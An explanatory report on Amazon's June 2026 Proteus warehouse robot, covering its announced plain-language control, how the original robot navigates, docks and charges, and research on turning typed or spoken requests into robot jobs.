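# Plain-language control and autonomy in Amazon's June 2026 Proteus robot

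## What Amazon showed in June 2026

Proteus is a low, wheeled robot that moves carts of packages around Amazon's warehouses by driving underneath them and lifting them. Amazon announced the original Proteus in June 2022, and it works in the parts of US warehouses where crews load and unload trucks. On 4 June 2026, the company presented a new Proteus. Amazon intends workers to assign it jobs anywhere on a site in ordinary language, and the robot to decide when to do each job and which route to take. Six months later, the company had not reported using the new Proteus in any warehouse.

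### The robot and the building it works in

Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* compares Proteus to a heavy-duty Roomba, the disc-shaped household vacuum cleaner, and Audacy's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that workers can 'talk' to* compares it to an oversized one in yellow and black. According to Amazon, the original Proteus is 7.8 inches (20 cm) tall and can lift nearly 900 pounds (about 400 kg). It also has a pair of "eyes" on the front. An Axios (2024) reporter who toured the Nashville warehouse where Proteus operates explained that the eyes turn towards anyone in the robot's path so that workers can be more confident it has detected them.

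Amazon's fulfillment centers are warehouses where it stores goods and picks, packs and ships orders. Fortune (2024) reported that the center that opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in October 2024 had eight different robot systems, including a multilevel storage system that could hold 30 million products and had thousands of mobile robots inside it.

The original Proteus handles one short stretch near the end of this process, after people and other machines have already found and packed the goods. In Nashville, a robotic arm named Cardinal stacks the packages onto a GoCart, Amazon's unpowered wheeled cart. Proteus takes the cart to the next step on its way to a truck, then goes back to the arm for another. Where there is no Proteus, a person pushes the cart. This happens in the dock area, where trucks come in and people walk about all day.

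That last fact determines what kind of vehicle can do the job. An automated guided vehicle, or AGV, follows a route built into the floor. Warehouse Automation's *Meet Amazon's First Fully Autonomous Mobile Robot* lists magnetic strips and buried wires as the traditional guides, and notes that installing them can require substantial renovation. An autonomous mobile robot, or AMR, needs no such guide. It uses sensors and a map of the building to locate itself, chooses its own path and stops when something comes too close.

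Proteus is Amazon's first AMR. The company's older mobile robots are closer to AGVs. One of them, Titan, follows a route set by a central controller along a grid of floor stickers, usually in an area fenced off from people. This design goes back to Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 and which The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) describes as an AGV maker. So when Amazon announced the original Proteus, the news was mostly that it could work beside people, outside any caged-off area, and Mui (2022) led with this point in *The Amazon robots are here, and they don’t even have to be*.

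The original Proteus is less autonomous than the word might suggest. It chooses its own path, but its jobs come from the warehouse management system, the software that tracks goods in a building and assigns tasks to people and machines. If an arriving truck needs a cart, that software sends the robot to fetch it. Amazon nonetheless called the original its "first fully autonomous mobile robot" when introducing it about four years before the 2026 version, so the claim of full autonomy is not new.

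### What Amazon claimed

Amazon made the announcement at its Delivering the Future event. It gave the location as London, but the event was more exactly in Dartford, east of the city, at the LCY3 fulfillment center. Davey (2026) reported from there for Reuters in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push*.

Amazon's first claim is that workers will give the robot a job the way they would ask a colleague, with "no technical commands and no programming interface". Much of the coverage took this to mean speech. The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026) says that "you talk to it", and Hart (2026) titled an article *Amazon develops a warehouse robot that workers can speak to*. But two days after the event, Amazon (2026) wrote in a news email that employees direct the robot with "simple, conversational text prompts",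 and PPC Land (2026) also reported text-based prompts. Typing is therefore the safer reading, though Amazon has not ruled out speech. In its announcement, Amazon credits "advances in AI" for the new ability without naming a model or specifying what device workers would type on.

The original Proteus seems to have received its jobs from Amazon's warehouse management system, not from commands written by dock workers. Amazon introduced it as a robot built "to be automatically directed to perform its work", which fits the company's later account of jobs arriving from that system. The talk of programming interfaces was therefore slightly misleading. Hart wrote that workers previously needed specialized software to direct the robots, and Engadget wrote much the same. Technicians may well use such software, but ordinary dock workers probably had little say in what the robot did next. If so, being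 able to ask it for something would be a larger change for them than a friendlier interface.

Amazon's second claim is that the new version can work anywhere that items need moving, from containers just arriving at a site to transfers between workstations, in delivery sites as well as fulfillment centers. The original stays in the dock area. Amazon has not said where the new version's limits are, but "anywhere" probably does not include upper floors or the fenced grids where the older robots drive.

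Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of Amazon Robotics, made the third claim, that a worker tells the robot what needs doing and "it figures out the priority, the route, the timing". The original Proteus already chooses its own route. Choosing the priority and timing may be new, because in Amazon's account of the original, the warehouse management system tracks when a truck is due and which cart it needs. Dresser did not explain whether the new robot makes these decisions on board or whether "it" includes the software behind the robot, which would be a very different design.

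Nearly every report of the event reprints his sentence, which makes it look better supported than it is, because they all repeat one executive's description of his own product.

### What people saw at Dartford

Reuters photographer Toby Shepheard photographed several Proteus machines at LCY3 on 4 June. The caption with Davey's report describes them as being "demonstrated" but doesn't specify what they were doing. The caption on an AFP picture in Dawn's *Amazon unveils robotic AI warehouse in UK* (2026) describes the next-generation robot as it "works" during the second day of the event. Dawn had published the story by the morning of 5 June, Pakistan time, so the second day was almost certainly 4 June, and the event must have opened the day before.

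Amazon published its own photographs. In one, employees in safety vests stand around a Proteus and watch it. In another, robots move blue carts while an employee assists. Amazon did not state where or when it took either photograph. The first caption describes the new robot as taking direction through conversational prompts, but does not describe anyone in the scene prompting it.

Pictures like these could prove little anyway. According to the caption to Hart's article, the design has hardly changed since 2022, so the two versions are hard to tell apart by eye when they are under a cart. The original also carries carts past people every day in Nashville. To demonstrate the new abilities, Amazon would have needed to show a worker typing a request and the robot going to the right cart and taking it to the right place. Adding a second, competing request would have been better still, because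 onlookers could have seen the system put one ahead of the other.

No published account describes even the simpler of these. Davey, reporting from the site, wrote that the robot "can respond to conversational prompts" and then quoted Dresser. The story doesn't give an example of a prompt or describe a cart being moved in response to one. Neither do the longer write-ups by The Robot Report, The Next Web and PPC Land, which explain the feature in terms close to Amazon's own.

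Amazon may have demonstrated the robot obeying a typed request and reporters may have left it out, but this seems unlikely. The language feature was the headline, so a journalist who had just seen it work would have had good reason to mention it. The public evidence suggests that Amazon showed the robot but only described the language feature. The announcement also gave no figures on the feature's performance or testing, such as how often the robot interprets a request correctly or how many requests Amazon's engineers have tried.

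### When the robot is due, and where the original works now

At the time of the event, Amazon was piloting the new Proteus in its own laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. It named no country, site or number of robots. The plan does not appear to have changed since. *Warehouse Robots At Your Service* (2026), in the July issue of Inbound Logistics, still described the robot as being in the laboratory, with European deployment yet to come, and no revised date had appeared by early December 2026.

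Some of the coverage gave a different impression. CNBC wrote that the robot "was launched" at the event, which a reader could easily take to mean it was in use. Dawn's headline announced a robotic AI warehouse, but the story was about a robot. The Robot Report wrote in a photo caption that Proteus "now has natural-language ability" and is expanding in Europe, although its article gives the laboratory status correctly further down. The Next Web, by contrast, wrote, "It is not shipping yet," and added that the 2027 rollout would be the real test of whether the system works as smoothly on a live floor as in a laboratory.

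The original Proteus's rollout is a rough guide to what "deployment" might mean at first. Amazon announced the robot in June 2022 and says the first one dates from October of that year and first worked in Nashville. Four years after the announcement, the company counted 25 sites with the robot, all in the United States. The new version could spread faster because Amazon now has years of experience building and maintaining a very similar machine, but a first European deployment in early 2027 could still mean a single building.

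Amazon announced that Proteus robots work in 25 buildings, and Reuters and most other outlets repeat that figure. The Robot Report, also citing Amazon, gave 24 on the same day. Neither source lists the sites, so the two counts can't be compared, and the difference may come from an earlier draft of the press material. Amazon's own published figure is the one to use. Amazon did not say how many Proteus robots work in these buildings.

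Amazon presented the robot as part of a plan to invest more than €10 billion in its European fulfillment centers over the next few years and add 25,000 people to their workforce. The investment covers far more than Proteus. John Boumphrey, an Amazon executive, told CNBC that in the company's experience robots had "actually driven up employment". Critics point to internal documents obtained by The New York Times. According to PPC Land's summary of them, Amazon's automation team thought the company could avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. PPC Land also reports that executives told the board in 2024 that automation could hold the US workforce level while sales doubled by 2033, leaving more than 600,000 positions unfilled. The two sides differ partly because Boumphrey was referring to jobs Amazon has added, while critics cite estimates of the jobs it would otherwise have had to add. Amazon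 has not specified how many of the 25,000 European jobs would be net new.

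## How the original Proteus finds, lifts and carries a cart

The new Proteus will still have to reach a cart, get underneath it, lift it and set it down in the right place, whatever a worker types to it. The original does this all day, and Amazon has explained roughly how. John Enright, a principal engineer at Amazon Robotics, gave the most technical account in a 2022 video about the robot's navigation. Wessling summarized his explanation in *How Amazon developed precision autonomy for Proteus AMR*. Amazon later published a profile of the robot's working day in Nashville, written in the first person as if by Proteus. Neither account gives a success rate for any step.

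### Reaching the right part of the floor

A job begins when the warehouse management system sends Proteus an order. Before planning a path, the robot finds its position using simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). It builds a map of its surroundings and uses the same sensors to locate itself on that map.

MathWorks, an engineering software company, explains how this works with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each scan produces a cloud of points marking where the laser hit something. Software aligns each new cloud with the earlier ones to extend the map. In its profile of Proteus, Amazon compares the result to GPS because the sensors show where the robot is on the map.

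Small errors in lining up the scans accumulate, however, and the estimated position can drift far from the true one. Matching a scan against a finished map corrects the drift, but only if the place looks different from other places. *High-Precision Docking of Differential-Drive Mobile Robots Through LiDAR and Vision Collaboration* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem for a two-wheeled robot that drives up to cabinets. Before its first job after each startup, the robot checks its position on the map against a printed tag at a workstation. If the two disagree by more than 25 cm or 10 degrees, it recalculates its position, and it doesn't set off without a valid check.

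A loading dock's rows of similar doors and carts could cause the same confusion. Amazon has not described how Proteus guards against it. A robot that mistook one dock door for the next would plan a sensible route to the wrong place, and it might well find a usable cart there.

### Getting under the cart

Navigation by map takes Proteus only to the general area of the cart. The robot's estimate of its own position is slightly off, and the cart may have shifted too, since it has wheels and anyone walking past can nudge it. In *Robotic Autonomous Trolley Collection with Progressive Perception and Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a robot located a trolley to within decimeters on the approach, then used lidar from 0.3 to 2 meters away to locate it to within centimeters. Proteus likewise uses high-precision lidar to find the carts exactly once it is near them.

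For the rest of the approach, Enright said, the robot first drives a small S-shaped curve to remove any sideways error in its position. It then drives straight ahead, "tunnels" under the cart and lifts it.

Proteus probably follows an S-curve because of its wheels. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon details new internally developed warehouse robots* (2022) calls it a two-wheeled robot, and a robot that steers by driving two wheels at different speeds can turn and move forwards or backwards, but it can't slide sideways. Amazon has not published details of the drive, but a robot that could slide sideways would have little need for an S-curve.

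Suppose Proteus arrives in front of a cart pointing the right way but 5 cm too far to the left. It has to follow an S-shaped path, turning right, driving at an angle until it reaches the cart's center line, and then turning left by the same amount to face forwards again. Its sideways speed equals its forward speed times the sine of the angle between its heading and the line it is trying to join (Zhang and Zhang). At 10 degrees, closing a 5 cm gap takes about 28 cm of forward travel. A steeper angle needs less room but requires a bigger turn at the end. The robot has room for these turns in front of the cart but very little between the cart's wheels, so it has to correct its position before driving between them.

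The straight run depends on the robot's heading. A robot that starts 2 degrees off will be about 3.5 cm to one side after a meter. Amazon has not published the clearance between Proteus and the cart's wheels, so it's hard to say how much error the robot can tolerate. If the error is too large, the robot hits the cart and may move it from the position the robot has just measured.

Amazon has published no docking results for Proteus either, but Zhang and Zhang's results suggest what a comparable robot can do. On 2 November 2026, their robot completed all 111 docking runs it started, 101 at the first attempt. The other ten needed a second approach, at least seven of them because the robot had stopped too far to one side. As the geometry would suggest, sideways error was harder to correct than error along the direction of travel. At the end of the runs, it was typically 5.9 mm, compared with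 1.5 mm along the direction of travel.

These figures probably overstate how well the technique would work for Proteus. They come from the test robot's own sensors, with no independent measurement of where it stopped. The cabinets also stood still and carried printed tags, which made them easier targets than a GoCart. Proteus presumably also backs out and tries again after a poor approach, though neither Enright's explanation nor Amazon's profile mentions this.

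The robot also has to pick up the right cart, but GoCarts are hard to distinguish by lidar, which measures shape, because they all have much the same shape. The software may rely on its record of where each cart stands, or the robot may read a label on the cart. Amazon has not specified which. Amazon's patent *Integrated obstacle detection and payload centering sensor system* describes a similar check for drive units that locate themselves with markers on the floor. The robot reads a marker on the storage unit above it and sends the identifier to the dispatch software, which confirms or rejects it. If the software rejects it, the robot can drive to the correct unit and start again.

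### Lifting the cart and setting it down

TechRadar's *Amazon's fully autonomous Proteus robot is ready to move your Prime Day* describes a video Amazon released in 2022 that shows the robot lifting a cart. The robot rolls under the cart to what appears to be the middle, spins 90 degrees and raises the whole cart off the floor. Amazon has not explained the spin. It may let the robot enter from one side and leave in another direction without turning the cart, which would take more floor space.

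Proteus is low enough to fit under a cart, but it then has to balance a load much taller than itself. A full cart can also be near the robot's weight limit of about 400 kg. According to Amazon's profile, some loaded carts weigh up to 800 pounds (about 360 kg), but Amazon's June 2026 announcement put the heaviest at close to 400 kg, which would leave almost no margin. The company may have rounded the weight up, or the carts may have become heavier since the profile.

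With a load like this, the robot needs to be close to the center of the cart before it lifts. The Amazon patent describes a drive unit that photographs the legs of the storage unit around it, calculates the center from their positions, and moves if it is off-center. While carrying the load, it compares new images of the legs with earlier ones. If the legs have shifted sideways, up or down, the load is slipping or swaying, and if they have vanished from view, it has fallen off. If the movement passes a set limit, the robot slows to a stop gently enough not to topple the load and sends an alert so that a technician can come. Proteus faces the same physical risks, but Amazon has not disclosed whether Proteus uses this system.

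When Proteus picks up a cart, it can measure its position against the cart itself. At the drop-off point, the lidar has only empty floor to scan, so Amazon uses a custom floor target named "fiducial plus". A fiducial is a printed marker that a camera reads to determine a robot's position precisely. Wessling reports that these targets help Proteus find its storage cells and correct its position to the millimeter.

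Enright's published explanation doesn't give Amazon's reasons for such precision, but the layout of the work suggests three. The next pickup starts where the robot leaves the cart, so a sloppy drop-off means a longer correction later. Carts that stand side by side need gaps between them. A robotic arm that packs a cart needs the cart in a known position, or it may put a package against the rim instead of inside.

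Amazon writes in the profile that Proteus doesn't need "any fencing or stickers". That is true of the journey itself, but unless Amazon has dropped them since 2022, the robot still depends on target marks on the floor at the end of it.

### A 20-hour day

On a typical day, Proteus works two shifts of about 10 hours each. Every two hours or so, it finds the nearest charging dock, backs into it and charges for about 15 minutes. If the charging falls within the shifts, each cycle lasts 2.25 hours, so Proteus charges about nine times in 20 hours, for a total of about 2.2 hours, or 11% of the time.

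A site therefore needs about nine robots to keep eight working. Because the charges are short, no robot is away for long, which matters if trucks leave to a timetable. But replacing two hours' worth of energy in 15 minutes requires a dock that supplies energy about eight times as fast as the robot uses it on average. Amazon calls each charge a "sip", so the charges may only partly replace that energy, with the battery running down gradually during the day and recovering in the four hours when the robot is off duty.

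Proteus also has to dock with its chargers. A robot that misses the contacts could sit there without charging and run out of power during a later job. Amazon says only that Proteus "interacts autonomously" with the chargers and has all of their locations.

### The arm that fills the carts

According to Amazon, a chute delivers packages in a pile to Cardinal, the arm that Proteus serves in Nashville. The arm picks one out, lifts it with suction, reads its label and places it in the right cart. It can handle packages of up to 50 pounds (23 kg).

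Amazon began testing Cardinal and Proteus together on an outbound dock near Nashville. Cardinal filled each cart with packages for a single zip code, and Proteus then drove the carts across the open floor to the trucks. Amazon said it had "lots of work to do to get this process humming". It has since installed both machines at its newer center in Shreveport, but it has not published how many carts they move in an hour.

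Pairing Proteus with the Cardinal arm makes it more important that Proteus takes the right cart at the right time. Each cart holds packages for one area, so taking the wrong cart could send every package in it to the wrong truck. Timing matters because Cardinal, which Amazon promotes as a way to turn batch sorting into continuous work, can work continuously only while it has a cart with space. If Proteus is late to remove a full cart and nobody has brought an empty one, the arm must wait or fill a cart for another area. Amazon has not said who or what brings the empty carts.

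### The people the robot depends on

Proteus has no arm, so it can't pick up a package that has fallen in its way. Amazon employs "floor monitors", who keep the robot's area clear and look for stray objects and spilled liquids. Spills are a hazard to people and could also disturb the robot's navigation. Robots like this usually estimate part of their movement from how far their wheels turn, and a wheel slipping on a wet floor makes that estimate wrong.

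Every 13 weeks, technicians take Proteus apart for preventive maintenance. Conor Vance, a mechatronics technician in Nashville, said in Amazon's profile that they clean the cameras, sensors and wheels, wipe the robot down with alcohol pads and run diagnostic tests from a computer. They replace faulty parts, and a diagnostic center tests the cameras. Without clean lenses, Vance said, the robot "wouldn't be able to see". A robot that works its two shifts every day spends about 1,800 hours on duty and charges about 800 times between services.

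Amazon estimates that its sites with advanced robotics will need 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles. The estimate covers every robot at those sites, from storage systems to sorting arms, and Amazon has not published a separate estimate for Proteus.

### How much the robot decided, and what carries over

Once it had an order, the original Proteus could already locate itself, choose a path, line itself up with the cart and go to charge at the nearest dock on its own. *Designing Proteus* (2024), a case study by Texas Instruments, which supplied some of the robot's processors, lists fast on-board vision processing and real-time control among Amazon's requirements. The robot therefore probably computes most of its movements on board rather than on a distant server.

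The warehouse management system, however, still chose the robot's jobs. Amazon's new claims about instructions, priority and timing concern how jobs are chosen, and a robot could gain all three abilities without changing how it gets under a cart.

The June 2026 announcement confirms little about the physical machine. Amazon writes that the new Proteus, "like its predecessor", will move heavy carts and cover long distances. The announcement doesn't mention SLAM, lidar, the S-curve, floor targets or Cardinal, and gives no height, lifting capacity, battery life or maintenance schedule.

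The new Proteus very likely keeps some of these features. It has to locate itself to travel freely around a building, and Amazon already has a working SLAM system that does this. Its outward design has hardly changed, which suggests that it still drives under its load and lifts it, and that its height and capacity are similar.

The floor targets are a harder case. In a dock area, Amazon can mark a limited number of storage cells in advance. If the new Proteus is to deliver wherever items need moving, Amazon must either mark many more places or accept less precise drop-offs elsewhere. An error of a few centimeters may not matter if a person will unload the cart by hand, but a robotic arm like Cardinal would probably still need the marker.

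Docking may also need new work. Amazon wants the new version to carry containers as they arrive at a site, but has not said whether these travel on GoCarts. If they don't, the robot will have to recognize other shapes, find their centers and fit between their legs. The charging figures may change too, because longer trips across a building use more energy per cart and take the robot farther from its charging docks. The original spends 11% of the day charging, but that is only a first guess for the new version.

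## How a worker's sentence becomes a job for the robot

The original Proteus gets its jobs from the warehouse management system. Amazon wants workers to also be able to give jobs to the new one, so software has to turn an everyday sentence into an order exact enough for a machine. Amazon has not explained how its software does this, but researchers have built many systems for the same purpose, and most work in much the same way. Their designs give a fairly specific idea of what Proteus would need and where it could go wrong.

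### What workers would use

Amazon's news email mentioned text prompts, so workers will probably type their requests. The robot is less than 8 inches tall, so a keyboard on it would be awkward to use. Workers seem much more likely to type on a handheld device or a workstation screen, which would also let them call a robot from the other side of the building.

Amazon doesn't say in its June 2026 announcement which languages the robot accepts, whether it repeats a request back for approval, or whether it asks a question when a request is unclear. No Amazon patent, research paper or interview appears to answer these questions or identify the AI model behind the interface. The choice of languages matters more than usual because the robot is going to Europe first. Amazon's other new robots there work in Hamburg and Barcelona, and the people on a single shift may not all share a first language.

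Another Amazon system offers a clue about the model. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Amazon already runs in its warehouses, in which language models follow written operating procedures to trace faults in robotic conveyors and process inventory tickets. The team started with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and trained them further on warehouse work. On a test of 13 kinds of warehouse reasoning, one of these models scored 38% below the reference model before the extra training and 6% above it afterwards. A larger model agreed with human experts on 94% of the ticket work. The large model that the team used as a teacher, however, was too slow for live fault-finding.

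Eluna shows that Amazon can adapt a fairly small model to its own warehouses, though Eluna doesn't give orders to Proteus. Speed was one reason Amazon adapted the model, and it would also matter to a worker waiting for a robot to accept a request.

If ordinary dock workers have no say in the original robot's jobs, a worker who notices two carts the management system missed has to push them by hand or find someone with access to the robot's software. With the new Proteus, that worker could type a request.

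The management system will presumably keep issuing the routine jobs, because it already tracks the trucks and having people type a request for every cart would make more work than it saved. The language interface would be a second source of jobs, mostly for exceptions.

### The group Amazon announced in 2025

On 4 June 2025, exactly a year before the Dartford event, Amazon announced a new group to develop agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Amazon said the aim was robots that "hear, understand and act on natural language commands". CNBC's *Amazon's R&D lab forms new agentic AI group* placed the group in Lab126, the research unit behind the Kindle e-reader and the Echo speaker, while Amazon's own description puts it within Amazon Robotics. The two units may have shared the work, but neither account explains the difference.

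Amazon gave two examples of the orders it had in mind. One was to move everything from a yellow tote on the robot's left into a gray one, and the other was "Load the trailer with all totes in the loading area." Proteus has no arm, so it could not do the first, and it could help with the second only if someone had already put the totes on carts. Amazon nonetheless named Proteus as the kind of machine this work would turn into a versatile assistant.

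In SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s secretive research lab is developing robots with integrated agentic AI software* (2025), Yesh Dattatreya, a manager at Amazon Robotics, said that work on the robots was at a very early stage and that Amazon had not decided what form they would take or when it would deploy them. A year later, the company presented language control for a robot it already had, doing the one kind of work that robot already did. This is a much smaller and more believable step than having a robot empty a yellow tote on request.

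Amazon has not confirmed that the group's work led to the new Proteus, though the timing and the mention of Proteus make it likely. One difference is that the 2025 robots were supposed to hear speech. Joseph Quinlivan, then vice president for fulfillment technology and robotics, also had a voice assistant in mind. In an interview Amazon published, he predicted "conversational robotics" built on the sort of AI agents behind Alexa+. If the new Proteus accepts only text, Amazon has either dropped speech or postponed it.

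### From the words to a job record

Suppose a worker asks Proteus, "Take the two full carts at station 12 to door 7 before the four o'clock truck." Amazon has not described its design for handling such requests, so the explanation below is an inference from the usual design of similar systems.

If the worker speaks, speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model then extracts the parts of the request. *DELIVER* (2025), a system for teams of delivery robots, sends speech to a Google transcription service and uses a language model to identify the pickup point, the drop-off point and the item. For the request about the carts, this method would extract "two full carts", "station 12", "door 7" and "before the four o'clock truck".

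The next step is grounding, which matches these words to particular carts, places and times in the building. A language model can't do this from the sentence alone, because the sentence doesn't show which carts are at station 12 this afternoon. The software has to look that up in the warehouse management system.

Places are easier. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language interface built for the kind of mobile robot that carries materials in warehouses. The language model chose from a list of the named places on the robot's map, and ordinary software converted each name into a position. The model never had to come up with coordinates itself, which it had no good way to do.

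For the two carts, the finished record might look like this, with invented identifiers and times:

| Words in the request | Entry in the job record | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Take ... to" | Job type: move a cart | Language model |
| "the two full carts" | Carts 318 and 342 | Warehouse management system |
| "station 12" | Pickup: floor positions 12A and 12C | Site map |
| "door 7" | Drop-off: two free positions beside dock door 7 | Site map and cart records |
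| "before the four o'clock truck" | Deadline: 15:40 | Truck timetable, minus 20 minutes for loading |
| None | Number of jobs: two | Proteus lifts one cart at a time |
| None | Requested by: worker's ID, at 15:05 | Login on the device |

Some of the most important entries aren't in the sentence. Proteus lifts one cart at a time, so the request becomes two jobs, which one robot could do in turn or two robots could share. The deadline is earlier than four o'clock, because a cart that reaches the door at 15:59 will probably miss the truck. To set it, the software needs a figure for how long loading takes. Ranking the two jobs against everyone else's is a separate decision.

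### Checking the job before the robot moves

The software should check that a job is allowed and possible before accepting it. In Chae and colleagues' design, the system rejects the whole request if any part fails a check, rather than carrying out the valid parts or quietly changing an impossible number to the nearest possible one. For example, if someone asks for a route through a closed zone, the robot stays with its previous mission. The system checks queued requests again before starting them, because a zone may have closed in the meantime.

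For Proteus, the checks would have to cover whether robots may enter the area around door 7, whether each cart is under the weight limit and whether there is room to put it down. The most useful check might be comparing each cart's destination with the truck's. The software could do this because each cart holds packages for a single area in the process Amazon described for its Nashville dock. If the worker typed 7 but meant 17, the destinations would probably not match, and the software could catch a mistake it couldn't detect from the sentence alone.

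The worker would then confirm the job by approving a message like "Carts 318 and 342 from station 12 to door 7 by 15:40", and the job would go out to a robot. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes an interface of this kind, which shows a person how it has interpreted an instruction before it changes the robots' plan. Confirmation takes the worker a few seconds per request and works only if people read the message. Someone who has approved fifty correct messages in a row may stop reading them.

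The stop command should skip all these steps. *VoiceGuard* (2026) describes a voice interface for a robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair. The interface checks other spoken requests before the arm moves, but it handles the stop command on the device itself, and the prototype arm halted every time. The testers were members of the laboratory using a fixed tray, so the result is weak evidence of how the interface would perform in a noisy building. The principle still applies to Proteus. The robot's safety sensors should halt it in an emergency anyway, but a worker who wants a loaded cart to stop shouldn't have to wait for a language model to interpret the request.

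### Three carts at station 12

Suppose three carts are standing at station 12, not two. If only two are full, the word "full" is enough to identify them and the robot can start. If all three are full, the software can check their destinations. If one is for a later truck, the worker almost certainly meant the other two.

The request is harder to interpret when the worker asks for two carts but three full ones are for the four o'clock truck. The worker may have miscounted, or someone may have filled the third cart after the worker looked. Either way, the worker would want all three moved, because a cart left behind would miss its truck. But the worker may also have held one back on purpose, perhaps because a package in it is damaged. The system can't tell from its records which of these happened, so it should ask. "There are three full carts for this truck. Should all three go?" would be a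 better question than "Which two?", because the worker may not know about the third cart.

A system that asked about everything would be slower than pushing the cart by hand, so it needs a rule for when to ask. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning*, the interface asks the user when an instruction lacks critical information. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) instead has the language model insert default values, which is reasonable for speed but a bad idea for choosing a dock door.

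Neither rule deals with the three carts, though. The worker left nothing out, but the sentence fits three different pairs of carts.

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed KnowNo, a method for this kind of problem. A language model lists the possible interpretations and gives each a probability. The robot keeps those whose probability is above a threshold. It acts if only one remains and asks for help if more than one does.

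The designers choose the threshold using example requests for which they know the right interpretation. For each example, they record the probability that the model gives to that interpretation. Suppose they have 99 examples and want the robot to keep the right interpretation at least 90% of the time. They rank the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold. If it is 25%, the robot keeps every interpretation with at least that probability. With the three pairs of carts at 40%, 33% and 27%, the robot keeps all three and asks which pair the worker means. If the truck records raise one pair to 90%, the robot keeps only that pair and can go ahead.

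The method has a limited mathematical guarantee. The 90% is an average over many requests, and it holds only if the real requests resemble the examples. A threshold set on requests from a warehouse in England in March might not suit one in Germany in December. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. A poor model gives low probabilities to right answers, which lowers the threshold, so more wrong interpretations pass it and the robot asks more often.

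Later work has mostly tried to cut the unnecessary questions. In *Towards Robots That Know When They Need Help* (2024), Mullen and Manocha also estimated whether each action was feasible in the robot's surroundings, so that the robot wouldn't ask about impossible options. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the model worked examples of reasoning about similar requests, which helped it distinguish real ambiguity from its own uncertainty.

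Checking feasibility should work especially well in a warehouse, because Amazon's software already has a record of where the carts are, while a household robot has to judge from camera images which objects are available. But the record can be wrong. If someone has pushed a third cart to station 12 without scanning it, the software finds only two carts, so it detects no ambiguity and doesn't request clarification.

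Asking also takes time, and the truck leaves at four. If only the second cart is unclear, the robot could fetch the first while it waits for an answer. The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers, since the worker may have put the device down and gone to unload something. Passing the question to a supervisor would be safer than guessing, but only if it happens early enough for someone to move the carts by hand.

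### How often language models get instructions right

Chae and colleagues ran the most relevant test, using 150 English commands that they wrote with some help from AI. The commands covered ten kinds of instruction, such as visiting places in order, avoiding a zone for a set time or keeping a distance from people. The team phrased each kind in five ways. The easiest was direct, and the harder ones included corrections, distracting details and indirect hints. Four small language models, running on a single workstation with an ordinary graphics card, converted the commands into structured instructions. For comparison, the team tested a program that looks for fixed keywords.

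| Method | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 44 | 101 | 5 | Under 1 millisecond |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 | 2.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 | 1.7 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 | 1.8 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 seconds |

The keyword program got 60% of the direct commands right but only 10% to 30% of the others. This is the main argument for using a language model, since workers won't all phrase a request the same way.

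Wrong commands that the system accepts matter most, because the robot starts doing something nobody asked for. A rejection is a nuisance, but the worker finds out and can try again. Qwen3.5-9B had the best result, with 3 wrong commands out of 145 accepted, or about 2%. At that rate, a building where workers typed 500 requests a day would still have about ten wrong jobs a day.

Automatic checks can't catch all of these mistakes. In six of the 40 wrong cases across the four models, the model left out a closed zone or an instruction to keep away from people. The remaining instruction was valid, so it passed. The team separately tested 100 contradictory instructions, and the models recognized the contradiction in 45 to 100 of them, depending on the model. The later checks raised the number of rejections to at least 96, but they can't detect a contradiction if the model has dropped one of the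 two conflicting clauses. A worker reading the confirmation message might notice the missing part.

Proteus could do better or worse than the models in the test. The newer models made fewer mistakes, and all four were tiny by 2026 standards, so Amazon could easily use a stronger one. But researchers wrote the commands at a desk, and people in a hurry misspell words, leave some out and use local names for places. The commands were also about places and restrictions, so the models never had to work out which of several similar carts a person meant.

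How designers set up the model also matters. In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026), a general language model without extra training produced usable output for only 3% of the test commands, compared with 71% to 76% for three other methods. Chae and colleagues also used models without extra training, but they included the required format and 15 worked examples in the prompt. The two tests used different commands, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too large to come from the choice of commands alone.

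Trials with other robots show similar success rates for short requests. In *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (2025), a walking robot took instructions in Indonesian at a university. One person wanted to get something from the laboratory cupboard and then solder it. The language model sent the robot to the cupboard and then to the soldering table, which the person hadn't mentioned. The robot succeeded in all 15 trials within one room and in 24 of 25 between nearby rooms. There were so few trials that a robot that failed 18% of the time would still complete 15 in a row about one time in 20.

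Longer requests are harder. *EduSim-LLM* (2026) tested simulated robots on 36 simple, 36 composite and 36 complex instructions. The robots carried out all the simple ones, 34 of the composite ones and 32 of the complex ones. The request about the two carts is probably not simple by this standard, because it combines a number, a condition, two places and a deadline.

*LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) describes a voice-controlled industrial robot arm that completed 39 of 50 commands. The language model often confused "back" meaning "return to something earlier" with "back" meaning "move backwards". Proteus could make the same mistake if a worker told it to "take the cart back". Several of the other failures came from retrieving the wrong information, which could send a warehouse robot to the wrong cart.

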